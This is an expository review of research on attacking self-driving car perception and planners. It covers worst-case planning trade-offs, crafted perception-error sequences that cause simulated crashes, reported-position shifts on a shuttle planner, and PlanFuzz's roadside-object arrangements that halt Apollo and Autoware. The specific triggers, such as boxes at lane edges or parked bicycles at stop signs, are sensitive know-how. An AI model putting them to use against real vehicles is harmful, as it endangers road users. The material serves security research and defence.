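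A system can therefore tolerate compromised sensors only if they make up less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate the largest number below half, which is two sensors out of five, or one out of three or four. Their ideal method finds the state that requires the fewest sensors to be compromised. Because this is slow to compute in general, they also offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. When several sensors measure a single distance, the faster method gives the median of their readings.

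The theorem implies that a car with lidar, cameras and radar could tolerate false readings from one type of sensor. It is only a rough guide to real cars, though, because their perception is not linear and their sensors do not all measure the same quantities. If five cameras feed the same trained model, an attacker might also mislead it through all of them with a single printed pattern. Comparing sensors cannot help against boxes beside the road, because none of the readings are false.

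Suppose a perception system makes a certain dangerous error with a probability of one in a million per frame, at ten frames a second. By chance, the error occurs about once every 28 hours of driving, and it usually does no harm because it has to coincide with a dangerous moment. If the car is vulnerable for one particular second, perhaps because a lorry is close behind it, the chance that the error occurs in that second is about one in 100,000. An attacker who can reliably cause the error raises that chance to nearly one.

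An attacker can also make the error last, which matters because many systems ignore an object that appears for a single frame. If each frame had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, ten errors in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Real errors tend to persist, since whatever confused the system in one frame is often still there in the next, but an attacker can repeat the error for as long as the attack works. Random testing would rarely produce such a sequence, so testers who want to know what an attacker could do have to search for harmful errors directly, as Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues did in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023).

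### The price of worst-case planning

A planner that prepares for every possible deception may never move the car. For example, if the set U includes a hidden pedestrian behind every parked car, the safest plan is not to drive.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) measured this loss in a simple setting. A software agent learns by trial and error to cross a grid of 25 cells. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching gold, and loses 10 for reaching a bomb. An attacker can make the agent's observed position a cell next to its true one. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest learned value Q for the cell it appears to be in. A cautious agent keeps a set M of all the cells it could be in, given its observations and moves, and chooses the action whose lowest Q over M is highest.

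With no attacker, the ordinary agent averaged 7 points over 500 training runs and the cautious agent averaged −687. In a log of 50 runs, about 70% of the cautious agent's attacker-free episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Although all the agent's observations were true, M still contained between three and four cells on average. On such a small grid, a one-cell error can put the agent next to the bomb, so the cautious agent kept avoiding moves that would have been safe from its actual position. In 268 of the 500 runs, it scored lower with no attacker than against any of the 21 trained attackers.

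Caution helped under attack. The cautious agent averaged −435 and the ordinary one −612, each against attackers trained specifically to defeat it. The cautious agent's attackers could see the set M. Attackers without this information lowered its average only to −159, so testing against them alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

Planning for the worst case lowered the score far less on a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by only half the length of a step. Without an attacker, the cautious agent averaged 3.7 points and the ordinary one 4.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. When an attacker searched for the most harmful false position, the cautious agent scored 2.0 while the ordinary agent fell to −20.8. The performance lost to worst-case planning thus depends heavily on how large the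 allowed errors are compared with the room for manoeuvre. A car in a narrow street next to parked vehicles has little room, so worst-case planning could reduce its performance more.

Some defences do not reduce performance when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to keep their decisions steady under small changes in the observed state, and in several of their test environments these agents also did better without an attacker. Their method does not search for the worst case before each action, whereas in the experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues most of the protection came from that search, so they could not get the benefit from training alone.

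A planner's caution is also a weakness that people can exploit. An attacker can stop a car with a sufficiently cautious planner by making it possible that the lane is blocked, without convincing the planner that it is. Wan and colleagues expected commercial planners to lean towards caution because a company can lose its reputation or even its business over a single fatal crash. They cited reports from before 2022 that human drivers had "bullied" driverless cars. Waymo's cars, for example, had trouble pulling away from stop signs because other drivers took advantage of their caution. A planner whose worst case includes only collisions is therefore easier to stop. If V also includes the harm from standing still in a dangerous place, the planner has to weigh that harm against the harm from a collision, and stopping is no longer automatically the safe choice.

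### Between the average and the worst case

Several methods give up some protection in return for a car that can still drive. Distributionally robust planning assumes that errors follow some probability distribution but does not assume that the planner knows which one. The planner maximises its average result under the worst distribution in a set 𝒟:

maximise over π: the minimum, over D in 𝒟, of the expected value of V(π, e)

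If 𝒟 contains a single distribution, this is ordinary planning under noise. If it contains every distribution over U, it is full worst-case planning. A useful case in between assumes that an attack occurs on at most a fraction ε of drives. The value of a policy is then

(1 − ε) × (its average result without an attack) + ε × (its result under the worst attack)

In the grid experiments, with average scores against the trained attackers used in place of the worst attack, the cautious agent on the small grid does better than the ordinary one only if ε is above about 80%. On the continuous grid, where the attacker searched for harmful positions, about 2% is enough. An engineer who applied this formula to a car would have to estimate how often people attack cars, and that rate can rise quickly once an attack becomes known.

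A closely related model is the robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément considers the case where new transition probabilities are drawn at random at every step and the planner never sees them. Only their averages affect the expected return, so the planner can treat this as a robust problem over a set of averages. This is usually less pessimistic than preparing for every extreme.

A planner can also be less cautious if it rules out lies that contradict its earlier observations. A car that was 30 metres behind a van a tenth of a second ago cannot now be 5 metres behind it. In the continuous grid, a cautious agent that ignored its history and considered every position near the one it observed averaged −0.6 points without an attacker, compared with 3.7 for the agent that used its history, and did worse than the ordinary agent under attack. Venkatesh and colleagues also propose, but have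 not tested, an agent that uses the worst-case rule only when its position is still very uncertain or its best two actions are nearly equal in value.

Planners can also account for a selection of harmful sensor errors. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a generative model produces errors that would make two vehicles collide at an intersection, and the planner simulates the encounter with each error. This focuses computation on harmful errors, which random sampling seldom finds. But the errors resemble sensor noise, so the planner may still fail when an attacker uses a mirror or a false sign. The method also cannot generate new failures once the vehicles are very close to the intersection, so it has to switch to another procedure there.

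### Security and ordinary safety

Some of these failures could happen without an attacker, so one could object that they are not a security problem. If an attacker only triggers failures that could also occur by accident, engineers who fix every accidental failure will also have stopped the attacks. This argument is stronger for large fleets. If each of a thousand cars makes a particular error with a probability of one in a million per frame, the error will occur somewhere in the fleet about every 100 seconds, so the operator should discover it without help from security researchers.

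Wan and colleagues accept that the stoppages they found could occur naturally and also fall within the scope of safety research, but argue that an attacker can trigger them more often and choose where and when. They therefore limited their search to things a person can easily control, such as boxes, bicycles and other vehicles, and left out the weather and the position of buildings.

The reply is convincing about risk, because engineers normally estimate a flaw's risk by multiplying its frequency by its average harm, and an attacker can raise both. A company that ranks flaws by how often they occur in ordinary driving might reasonably fix the rarest last, even if one of them is the easiest for an attacker to reproduce with a few boxes. Accidental failures can also help attackers, since anyone who sees a video of a stranded car can try to recreate the scene.

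The objection is stronger for repairs. If a planner stops for boxes well clear of its lane, the same fix protects it from both careless and malicious people, and it makes little difference which team finds the flaw. The objection fails for attacks with no realistic accidental equivalent, such as laser pulses timed to a particular lidar or a pattern computed to mislead a particular model. Ordinary driving would almost never reveal the weaknesses these attacks exploit, even to an operator with thousands of cars.

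## Small errors in object and position reports that cause a crash

A planner can handle thousands of ordinary perception errors and still crash because of one particular combination of small ones. Sadeghi and colleagues at Five AI adjusted a simulated driving system until random errors no longer caused collisions, then searched for errors that did.

### A system adjusted to survive ordinary errors

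The researchers added realistic mistakes to the simulated car's list of nearby vehicles using a perception error model, which imitates a detector's errors without processing images. To build it, they ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data, on recorded drives from nuScenes and trained a small neural network on the results. The network takes a vehicle's true position, size and heading, and how much of it is out of view, and estimates how likely BEVFusion is to detect the vehicle and how far off the reported position will be.

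The researchers tested two planners in the CARLA simulator. One follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard traffic formula. In one scenario it had to follow a vehicle moving at constant speed, and in another it had to follow a vehicle that was overtaking a stationary one. The other planner computes its path by numerical optimisation. It had to overtake a stationary vehicle despite oncoming traffic, turn left across oncoming traffic at a T-junction, and turn right at a T-junction. For each of the five scenarios, the researchers chose settings under which 100 random draws from the error model caused no collision.

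A hundred draws without a collision is weak evidence of safety. If each draw independently causes a collision with probability p, the chance of no collisions in 100 draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0295. The test therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 3%. For n draws without a collision, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million draws.

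Even the 3% limit may be too optimistic, because it holds only if the draws weren't used to choose the settings. A setting with a true collision rate of 5% has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing the test. If engineers try 100 such settings, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. They would need fresh draws to test the setting they choose.

### The search

At each moment, the search can change each vehicle's reported position and heading, and whether the vehicle appears in the list. Of the errors that cause a collision, it looks for those with the highest perception score. It is a black-box method because it only runs the simulation and checks whether the car crashes.

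The search first tests which vehicles matter by removing one from the list for the whole drive, running the scenario, and repeating this for every other vehicle. It keeps the vehicles whose absence causes a crash.

The search then shortens the gap by bisection. Suppose the car crashes when an oncoming vehicle is missing for all of a 16-second drive. The search then removes the vehicle only from second 8 onwards. If the car still crashes, the search tries starting the gap at second 12, and if not, at second 4. It narrows down the end of the gap the same way.

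In the last phase, the search restores the missing detections in a random part of the gap and adds small position and heading errors to them. It keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes. The search has to start from a crash because the system withstands most small errors, so starting from perfect perception would uncover almost none that cause one. Sadeghi and colleagues took this idea from the Boundary Attack, a method for fooling image classifiers.

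Their main score was the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over five kinds of error] / 10

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how reliably a detector finds objects without reporting false ones. The five errors are the detector's average errors in the position, size, heading, speed and a descriptive attribute of the objects it finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

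The table shows the attacks that resulted when the search maximised this score. The counts cover all the vehicles in a scenario over the whole drive.

| Scenario | Planner | Missed / correct after bisection | Missed / correct at the end | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | IDM | 172 / 293 | 148 / 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following an overtaking vehicle | IDM | 69 / 613 | 67 / 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
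| Overtaking | Optimisation | 63 / 278 | 22 / 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | Optimisation | 70 / 747 | 27 / 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | Optimisation | 48 / 330 | 1 / 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, the car crashed with one missed detection and 389 correct ones. The reported positions were wrong by 6 centimetres on average and the headings by 0.04 radians, or about 2 degrees. The formula deducts only (0.06 + 0.04)/10 = 0.01 points for these two errors together. The score also doesn't depend on when errors occur, but the attacks concentrated them in the moments when the car was close to another vehicle. In some attacks, clusters of position errors shifted step by step, which misled the tracker.

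The left turn was the easiest to attack. The simplest task, following a vehicle at constant speed, was much harder to attack, and the car crashed only when nearly a third of the detections were missing. Maximising a second score, which penalises long unbroken gaps in the detections, reduced the missed detections to two in the overtaking scenario and six in the right turn, but raised the mean position errors to 0.21 and 0.14 metres.

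Most of the attacks scored higher than BEVFusion did on 99% of a held-out part of nuScenes. This comparison probably favors the attacks, because the simulated system received the true size and speed of every vehicle. The attacks lost no points for the size and speed errors that a real detector makes.

### Why small random changes undo the attack

Under the error model, the errors used in the attacks are quite likely. Their likelihoods fall in the 95th to 99th percentiles of the likelihoods of BEVFusion's real errors, yet none of the 100 random draws in each scenario had caused a crash.

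A combination of errors can be rare even when each error is ordinary. Suppose an attack involves 390 detections, each with two position coordinates and a heading, for a total of 1,170 numbers. If the crash happens only when every number is within a range where it falls 99% of the time, the probability of the combination is 0.99¹¹⁷⁰, or about one in 130,000. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all harmful combinations, so they could not say whether it exceeds an acceptable limit.

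The experiments tested how exact the errors have to be by adding random position noise to each attack and randomly removing or restoring detections. As these changes grew, the share of runs that still ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Many errors that closely resemble an attack are therefore harmless, even though their perception scores are just as good.

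This means a particular attack is unlikely to recur by accident. It also means an attacker would need very precise control over the object list.

Adding random noise to the list would not necessarily protect a car. The search maximises the score while requiring that the car still crashes. This pushes the attack towards the edge of the range that causes a crash, so some of the attack's fragility comes from the search itself. An attacker who accepted a lower score could look for errors that still cause a crash after noise is added. The noise would also make ordinary driving less accurate. The test examined only errors close to known attacks, so it can't show how many other attacks exist.

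The experiment has other limits. The researchers changed the object list in software and proposed no physical means of producing the errors. Cardboard or mirrors can falsify what a lidar reports, but this attack needs a specific error in each of several hundred detections. The simulation was also partly open-loop, because the other vehicles repeated precomputed movements while the car replanned in response to the false reports. Sadeghi and colleagues saw very little difference from full closed-loop tests, because their scenarios involved little interaction. On a real road, an oncoming driver might brake and prevent the crash.

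### Other searches for harmful errors

An earlier study, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), used a directed search to find hazardous faults in driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. The faults it studied were accidental computer faults, and simulating all 98,400 on its list would have taken 615 days. A probabilistic model of the driving system picked out 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous. Several weeks of random testing, covering 5,000 faults, produced no hazards. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the directed search, since 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about 23 of the 460 hazardous faults, so the random tests must have used a different mix.

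Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, improved on the error model used by Sadeghi and colleagues. They argued that models which alter each object separately cannot reproduce false objects, duplicate detections or errors that affect a whole group of vehicles. Their model uses the entire scene and the map. They trained versions of it to imitate three camera-based detectors, then used these to test a learned planner on real nuScenes recordings instead of a few simulated scenarios.

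The model turns a set of hidden variables into a pattern of errors, and the search adjusts those variables to bring the planned path closer to another vehicle. A limit on how far each variable can move from its average keeps the errors plausible. For one detector, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes with the model's most typical errors. This rose to 4.47% when the search could move each variable by up to one standard deviation, and to 6.20% with a limit of three. The errors in the successful attacks were no larger than the real detector's.

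These results confirm that plausible errors can make a learned planner fail, but in about 94% of scenes the search found no collision within its limits. Sadeghi and colleagues succeeded in all five of their scenarios, perhaps because they had chosen ones in which the car had to interact closely with other traffic. The newer test was also open-loop and checked only a single three-second plan in each scene.

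Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested similar errors without optimising them. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights and altered the object reports in about half of them. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, delays and a drift in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought the cars closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Small position errors thus seem dangerous mainly when someone chooses their timing and combination.

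### Do perception scores predict driving?

Detection scores predict how well a car drives on average. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, connected 16 lidar detectors to the same learned planner and drove them in the CARLA simulator. The strength of the correlation between the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and the number of collisions was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. A planner-aware score, which measures how far detection errors move the planned path, reached only 0.77. Small errors can still cause a crash in an attack, because the correlation reflects the detectors' typical errors and an attacker needs only one unusual combination. The study also used a single planner, and others may react to different errors.

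More recent work examines individual decisions and finds a looser connection between detection quality and decision quality. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, compared a detector at low and high image resolution and measured the effect on a simple braking controller. In the nuScenes dataset, higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames, and sometimes made it worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus it had missed at low resolution, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard even though the bus was not in its path. Among frames in which both detection and the decision changed, one improved while the other got worse in 25% to 51% of cases, depending on which of several measures of detection quality was used.

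Researchers have therefore proposed scores that give more weight to dangerous errors. *Planning-aware Average Precision*, a measure from *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), counts only objects that are in view and matter to the planner. It treats an object as missed if the detector places its nearest surface too far beyond the true one. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly rewards reports that cover the side of an object facing the car and do not place it too far away. Combining this measure with NDS raised the correlation with collisions in closed-loop simulation from 0.81 to 0.93. BEVFusion, the detector that Sadeghi and colleagues imitated, looked weaker under the safety measure than under the usual ones. Applying the same principle in training reduced an end-to-end model's collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%.

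Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score each error by the braking or steering it would demand. For a phantom vehicle at distance R, which the car is approaching at relative speed Δv, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / [2(R − Δv × t)]

where t is the car's reaction time. The total score also depends on how long the phantom lasts. In one recording, a phantom that persisted for 19 seconds demanded only gentle braking at any moment, but the accumulated loss of speed was 7.2 metres per second. Depending on the detector and the dataset, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for concern.

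These scores would probably still miss the left-turn attack. Kaul and colleagues count a vehicle as correctly detected if the reported centre is within 2 metres of the true one, so a 6-centimetre shift would not register as an error. Liao and colleagues compare distances as ratios, and 6 centimetres is only 0.6% of the distance to a vehicle 10 metres away. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth examining, but say the scores cannot replace closed-loop tests. *EPSM* (2025), which combines object and lane detection in one safety score, likewise warns that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

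Another approach is to test, while the car is driving, where an error would change the planner's action. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert a hypothetical object at many positions around the car and record where it would change the action. Their system then examines at high resolution only those areas and the detected objects on which the current action depends. It chose the same action as full high-resolution perception in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. For some simple planners, they prove that the two actions always match if the high-resolution detector gives the same results on part of an image as on the whole, and if the examined areas include every object that could change the action.

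This could help defend the car by directing attention to the reports an attacker would gain most from falsifying, but the researchers did not test that. They guarantee only that the car acts as it would with full high-resolution perception, so a deception that also fools the high-resolution detector would pass the check.

### False reports of the car's own position

An attacker can also falsify the car's own position instead of the list of other vehicles. The 2023 workshop paper *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, by Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, tests this on OpenPlanner 2.5. This rule-based planner drives iseAuto, an autonomous shuttle developed at Tallinn University of Technology.

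OpenPlanner generates several parallel tracks along the road and calculates a cost for each:

cost = w₁ × (distance from the central track) + w₂ × (changing track) + w₃ × (collision risk lengthwise) + w₄ × (collision risk sideways) + w₅ × (poor visibility)

The weights w₁ to w₅ set the importance of each factor, and the car follows the track with the lowest score. If two tracks have nearly the same score, a small change in the car's reported position can reverse their ranking.

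The attacker in this study already has access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through a compromised software library, and knows the cost formula. In simulation, the car had to overtake a slower vehicle while the attacker either shifted its reported position or delayed the position messages. The researchers ran the manoeuvre 300 times without an attack and 100 times with each type of attack.

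| Change to the reported position | Overtook successfully | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% |
| 20–25 cm sideways | 24% | 24% |
| Intermediate shift sideways | 2% | 5% |
| About 1 m sideways | 0% | 13% |
| 20–25 cm lengthwise | 24% | 23% |
| Intermediate shift lengthwise | 5% | 58% |
| About 1 m lengthwise | 0% | 34% |
| 0.3-second delay | 51% | 20% |
| 0.6-second delay | 47% | 21% |
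| 1-second delay | 29% | 41% |

The smallest shift halved the success rate and made collisions about five times as frequent. Larger sideways shifts caused fewer collisions because the car usually braked and got stuck in the passing lane. With a delay of only 0.3 seconds, collisions rose from 4.6% to 20%, so Roberts and colleagues' conclusion that short delays have little effect is true of the success rate but not of collisions.

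The attacker only had to apply a fixed shift during the overtaking manoeuvre, whereas the attacks by Sadeghi and colleagues required a search for an exact sequence of errors. The presentation slides by Roberts and colleagues describe the small shifts as below the threshold of normal noise but give no figure for it. If that is right, a monitor that looks only for unusually large errors would not detect the attack.

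The shuttle study's main weakness is its baseline. Even without an attack, the planner failed to complete nearly half of its overtaking manoeuvres, which the researchers attribute to software still under development. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) also reports a low baseline for one of its two planners. When given the true positions of the objects in view of the cameras, that planner succeeded in only 56.8% of the test events, while the other succeeded in 89.7%. The rise in collisions in the shuttle study is too large to be chance, but a more reliable planner might have tolerated the same shift.

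Roberts and colleagues suggest running a second planner alongside the first, so that the car can stop or switch planners if their paths differ. The second planner would need its own source of position data, because two planners that receive the same false position could produce the same bad path.

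## Roadside objects that stop a car on a clear road

A planner can stop a car for no good reason even when its information is accurate. In 2022, Wan and colleagues built a tool called PlanFuzz to find such mistakes. It places ordinary objects around a simulated car and looks for arrangements that cause a semantic denial of service, meaning a needless stop or an abandoned manoeuvre. They ran it on Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and an Autoware planner, and found nine flaws.

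### A lane that seems too narrow

Before driving on, Apollo 5.0 checks whether its lane is wide enough for the car. It starts with the space between the lane's left and right edges, then adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to the lane-facing side of each stationary object. However far the margin reaches into the lane, the planner reduces the usable width by that distance. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, it marks the lane as blocked.

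The narrowest urban lanes in the United States are 2.7 metres wide. With an object just outside each edge of such a lane, the usable width is

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The code gives the car's width as 2.11 metres, so the planner calculates that the car does not fit, although it would have almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there.

Objects at the edges block any lane narrower than w + 2b, where w is the width of the car and b is the margin on each side. For Apollo this limit is 2.91 metres, so the flaw affects only narrow lanes. The Autoware planner used a margin of 1.2 metres, and Wan and colleagues put its limit at 4.35 metres, wider than common city and motorway lanes. In a 2.7-metre lane, even objects 80 centimetres outside the edges could stop the car.

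### How PlanFuzz searches

To tell a mistaken stop from a justified one, PlanFuzz uses planning invariants, which are rules of the form

if the lane is safe to drive, the planner does not stop

A computer cannot check "safe to drive" directly. Wan and colleagues replaced it with conditions on the added objects, which they derived from driving norms such as those in California's driver handbook. A stationary object must lie entirely outside the lane, so every corner p of the object has to satisfy

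|l(p)| > half the lane width

where l(p) is the sideways distance from p to the centre of the lane. A pedestrian must be off the road and not heading for the lane. Another vehicle must either keep to a different lane or follow the car at a safe distance. If all the added objects meet their conditions and the planner still stops, PlanFuzz reports a flaw. The researchers wrote rules of this kind for eight situations, including lane changes, intersections and parking.

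PlanFuzz gives the planner each object's true position, size and type, so a perception error cannot cause a stop. It places objects at random, then corrects any that break the rules. If a random change would push a box into the lane from one side, PlanFuzz moves the box to the other side. This keeps the road clear while letting the search cover both sides.

PlanFuzz measures how close each arrangement came to causing a stop, using the numbers that the planner's code compares before it decides. In the 2.7-metre lane with nothing nearby, the usable width exceeds the car's width by 0.59 metres. One box at the edge reduces this surplus to 0.19 metres. The car still drives on, but because the surplus has shrunk, PlanFuzz keeps the box and varies the rest of the scene. A second box on the other side brings the surplus to −0.21 metres, and the car stops.

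Slightly simplified, PlanFuzz scores each arrangement as

distance = sum, over the relevant conditions in the code, of (steps from the condition to the stop decision) × (gap between the two numbers compared)

PlanFuzz scales each gap to lie between 0 and 1, and uses 1 if the code never reaches the condition. Conditions that affect the decision only indirectly count for less. It keeps the arrangements with the shortest distances, alters and combines them, and repeats until it finds a flaw or goes 100 rounds without improvement.

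The searches started from 28,789 planning decisions in 40 simulated drives. One of the researchers, who already knew the planners' code well, prepared it in less than an hour. PlanFuzz can prove that a planner has a flaw but not that it has none, and it finds examples of harmful arrangements rather than all of them.

### The nine flaws

Seven of the flaws are in Apollo and two are in Autoware. The Apollo flaws affect both versions tested, and Wan and colleagues confirmed that they were also in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

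| Situation | Planner | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Lane following | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Lane following | Autoware | Vehicles in the neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |
| Intersection with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
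| Intersection with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away from the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Intersection with a stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Lane change | Apollo | A vehicle following the car | No lane change, so the car may never arrive |
| Passing a blocked lane | Apollo | An object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
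| Passing a blocked lane | Apollo | Objects beside the road | Permanent stop |

*Lane following.* Autoware applies its 1.2-metre margin to moving vehicles as well as stationary objects. If vehicles appear in the lanes on both sides at once, the planner can treat every path ahead as blocked and brake hard, even though both vehicles are staying in their lanes.

At a crosswalk, Apollo stops for anyone standing within a set distance of its path, and that distance is large enough to include people who are off the road. It treats a moving pedestrian as approaching if the angle between their walking direction and the direction from them to the car is less than 90 degrees. Someone who has finished crossing and is walking along the pavement towards the car meets this condition, even with no intention of stepping into the road.

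At a four-way stop, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for them to leave. It treats a bicycle as waiting in a lane if it is within 5 metres of the lane's centre, although even a motorway lane extends only about 1.8 metres either side of its centre. It does not check whether the bicycle has a rider. The wait has a time limit if only one vehicle or bicycle is on the list, but not if there are two.

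Before changing lanes, Apollo checks for nearby vehicles with any part of their body within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane. This zone extends into the car's current lane. If both lanes are 3.5 metres wide, their centres are 3.5 metres apart, so a 2.11-metre-wide vehicle driving in the middle of the current lane has its closest side 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the centre of the target lane. The planner therefore treats such a vehicle close behind the car as blocking the lane change.

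If a parked van blocks the only lane in the car's direction, Apollo has to use the oncoming lane to pass. It does not try if something is directly in front of the van, because it treats the van as waiting in a queue. The rule makes sense in a traffic jam, and a human driver might also wait for a while. This is the least clear-cut of the nine flaws, since waiting is a mistake only if it continues indefinitely, as Apollo's does.

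The last flaw is a programming error. Before using the oncoming lane, Apollo estimates how much of its view each object blocks by sweeping an imaginary beam across the scene and recording the angles where the object begins and ends. The code does not reset these angles between objects, so two small boxes on opposite sides of the road can count as one very wide obstacle. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight flaws to overcautious settings or rules.

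### What makes the search fast

Wan and colleagues compared PlanFuzz with two reduced versions of it and with Protobuf-mutator, a general-purpose fuzzer (a program that feeds software altered inputs until something fails). They ran each method ten times from each starting scene, for up to 24 hours per run.

| Search method | Average time to find a flaw | Time to find Apollo's lane-width flaw |
|---|---|---|
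| Full PlanFuzz | 46 seconds | 165 seconds |
| Random sampling in place of guidance | 208 seconds | 1,278 seconds |
| Guidance without enforcing the rules for objects | 165 seconds | 276 seconds |
| General-purpose fuzzer | Nothing in 24 hours | Nothing in 24 hours |

Random sampling took about 4.5 times as long as the full tool, but much of the difference comes from Apollo's lane-width flaw. That flaw requires two objects in the right places, and a search without guidance doesn't measure the progress made by placing the first one. For the other eight flaws, random sampling took only about 2.4 times as long on average. Enforcing the rules mattered more for those eight, since the search took almost five times as long without it. Guidance or rule enforcement alone was enough to find all nine flaws within a day, while the fuzzer, which has neither, found none.

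These averages cover only starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, which favours the full tool. A developer also could not expect to test a whole planner in 46 seconds, because most of the time would go on scenes without flaws.

### From the simulator to a car park

PlanFuzz tests the planner in isolation, so a flaw it finds might disappear in a complete system, for example if perception ignored objects beside the road. To check for this, the researchers reproduced three of the flaws in the LGSVL simulator with the full driving software running, including perception and control, and repeated each test more than ten times.

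In the Autoware test, the researchers put two cardboard boxes well outside the lane. The car began to brake as soon as it detected them and stopped about 10 metres short. After about 30 minutes it had not moved, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it never would. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, describes a version of the test on a motorway exit, where the sudden stop led to a rear-end collision. Such a collision also requires a following vehicle that is too close or too slow to react.

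In the stop-sign test, the Apollo car drove through an empty intersection normally, but it stayed at the stop line when two bicycles were parked beside the road. In both versions of the lane-change test, another vehicle followed the car. The car changed lanes to the left as planned when the following vehicle drove slightly to the right in its lane, but stayed in its lane and missed its turn when that vehicle drove slightly to the left, although the target lane was empty. Little differed between the two versions except the following vehicle's sideways position, which is good evidence that the sideways threshold caused the failure.

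The physical experiment tested only the Autoware flaw with stationary objects. The researchers marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park and placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. Under Autoware's rule, this left 3.5 − 2 × 1.2 = 1.1 metres of usable width. For safety, a person drove the test car, a lidar-equipped Lincoln MKZ, along the lane. The researchers then ran Autoware's detection and planning software on the recorded data. The software detected both objects correctly, and its planner produced a stop decision in every frame.

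This shows that real lidar data can trigger the flaw. But the test was open-loop, so it does not show how a car controlled by Autoware would have behaved as it slowed down. None of the experiments used a commercial planner, although people have stopped commercial robotaxis in the street by other means. An operator could also send help to a stranded robotaxi, whereas the simulated cars had to get moving again on their own.

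### The trade-off over safety margins

The programming error needs only a patch, but the other eight flaws are harder to repair because caution also prevents collisions. In a 2.7-metre lane, the largest margin that lets a 2.11-metre car pass between objects at the edges is

(2.7 − 2.11) / 2 = 0.295 metres

Apollo's developers could reduce the margin to this value, but the margin is there partly to absorb errors. If perception places a box 0.2 metres further from the car's path than it really is, a margin of 0.4 metres leaves 0.2 metres of real clearance, while a margin of 0.295 metres leaves less than 0.1. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that developers may already have tuned these margins for safety, so reducing them could cause crashes. In UCI News, Wan called the caution logical, but said that the software could "err on the side of being overly conservative" and turn a car into an obstruction.

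One suggested defence is a safety margin that depends on speed. Suppose a car's heading is wrong by 1 degree for half a second. It drifts about 12 centimetres sideways at 50 kilometres an hour, and about 2 centimetres at 10 kilometres an hour. If the planner allows another 20 centimetres for errors in the reported positions, it needs a margin of 0.32 metres at the higher speed and 0.22 metres at the lower one. Only the lower figure fits within the 0.295-metre clearance, so the car would slow down and pass between the boxes. An attacker could still delay the car by a few seconds but could no longer block the street.

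These numbers are only an illustration. A real margin would also have to account for factors such as vehicle size and road conditions, and Wan and colleagues left its design to future work. A variable margin would not help with every flaw. A car that waits for parked bicycles needs a better way to tell who is really waiting, or a time limit that always applies. With a time limit, though, the car might pull out in front of a driver who was merely slow to start.

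They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, which seems less promising. Rubbish bins stand on both sides of many streets on collection day, and the car has to get past them no matter who put them there. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, says in CleanTechnica's *UCI Researchers* that vehicles cannot distinguish objects left by accident from those left on purpose.

### Later versions and later tests

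According to their presentation slides, Wan and colleagues notified 24 companies developing self-driving vehicles. Neither Baidu nor Autoware's developers appear to have published a reply or a fix for the nine flaws. Autoware's current documentation describes a different planner, so its two flaws may no longer exist.

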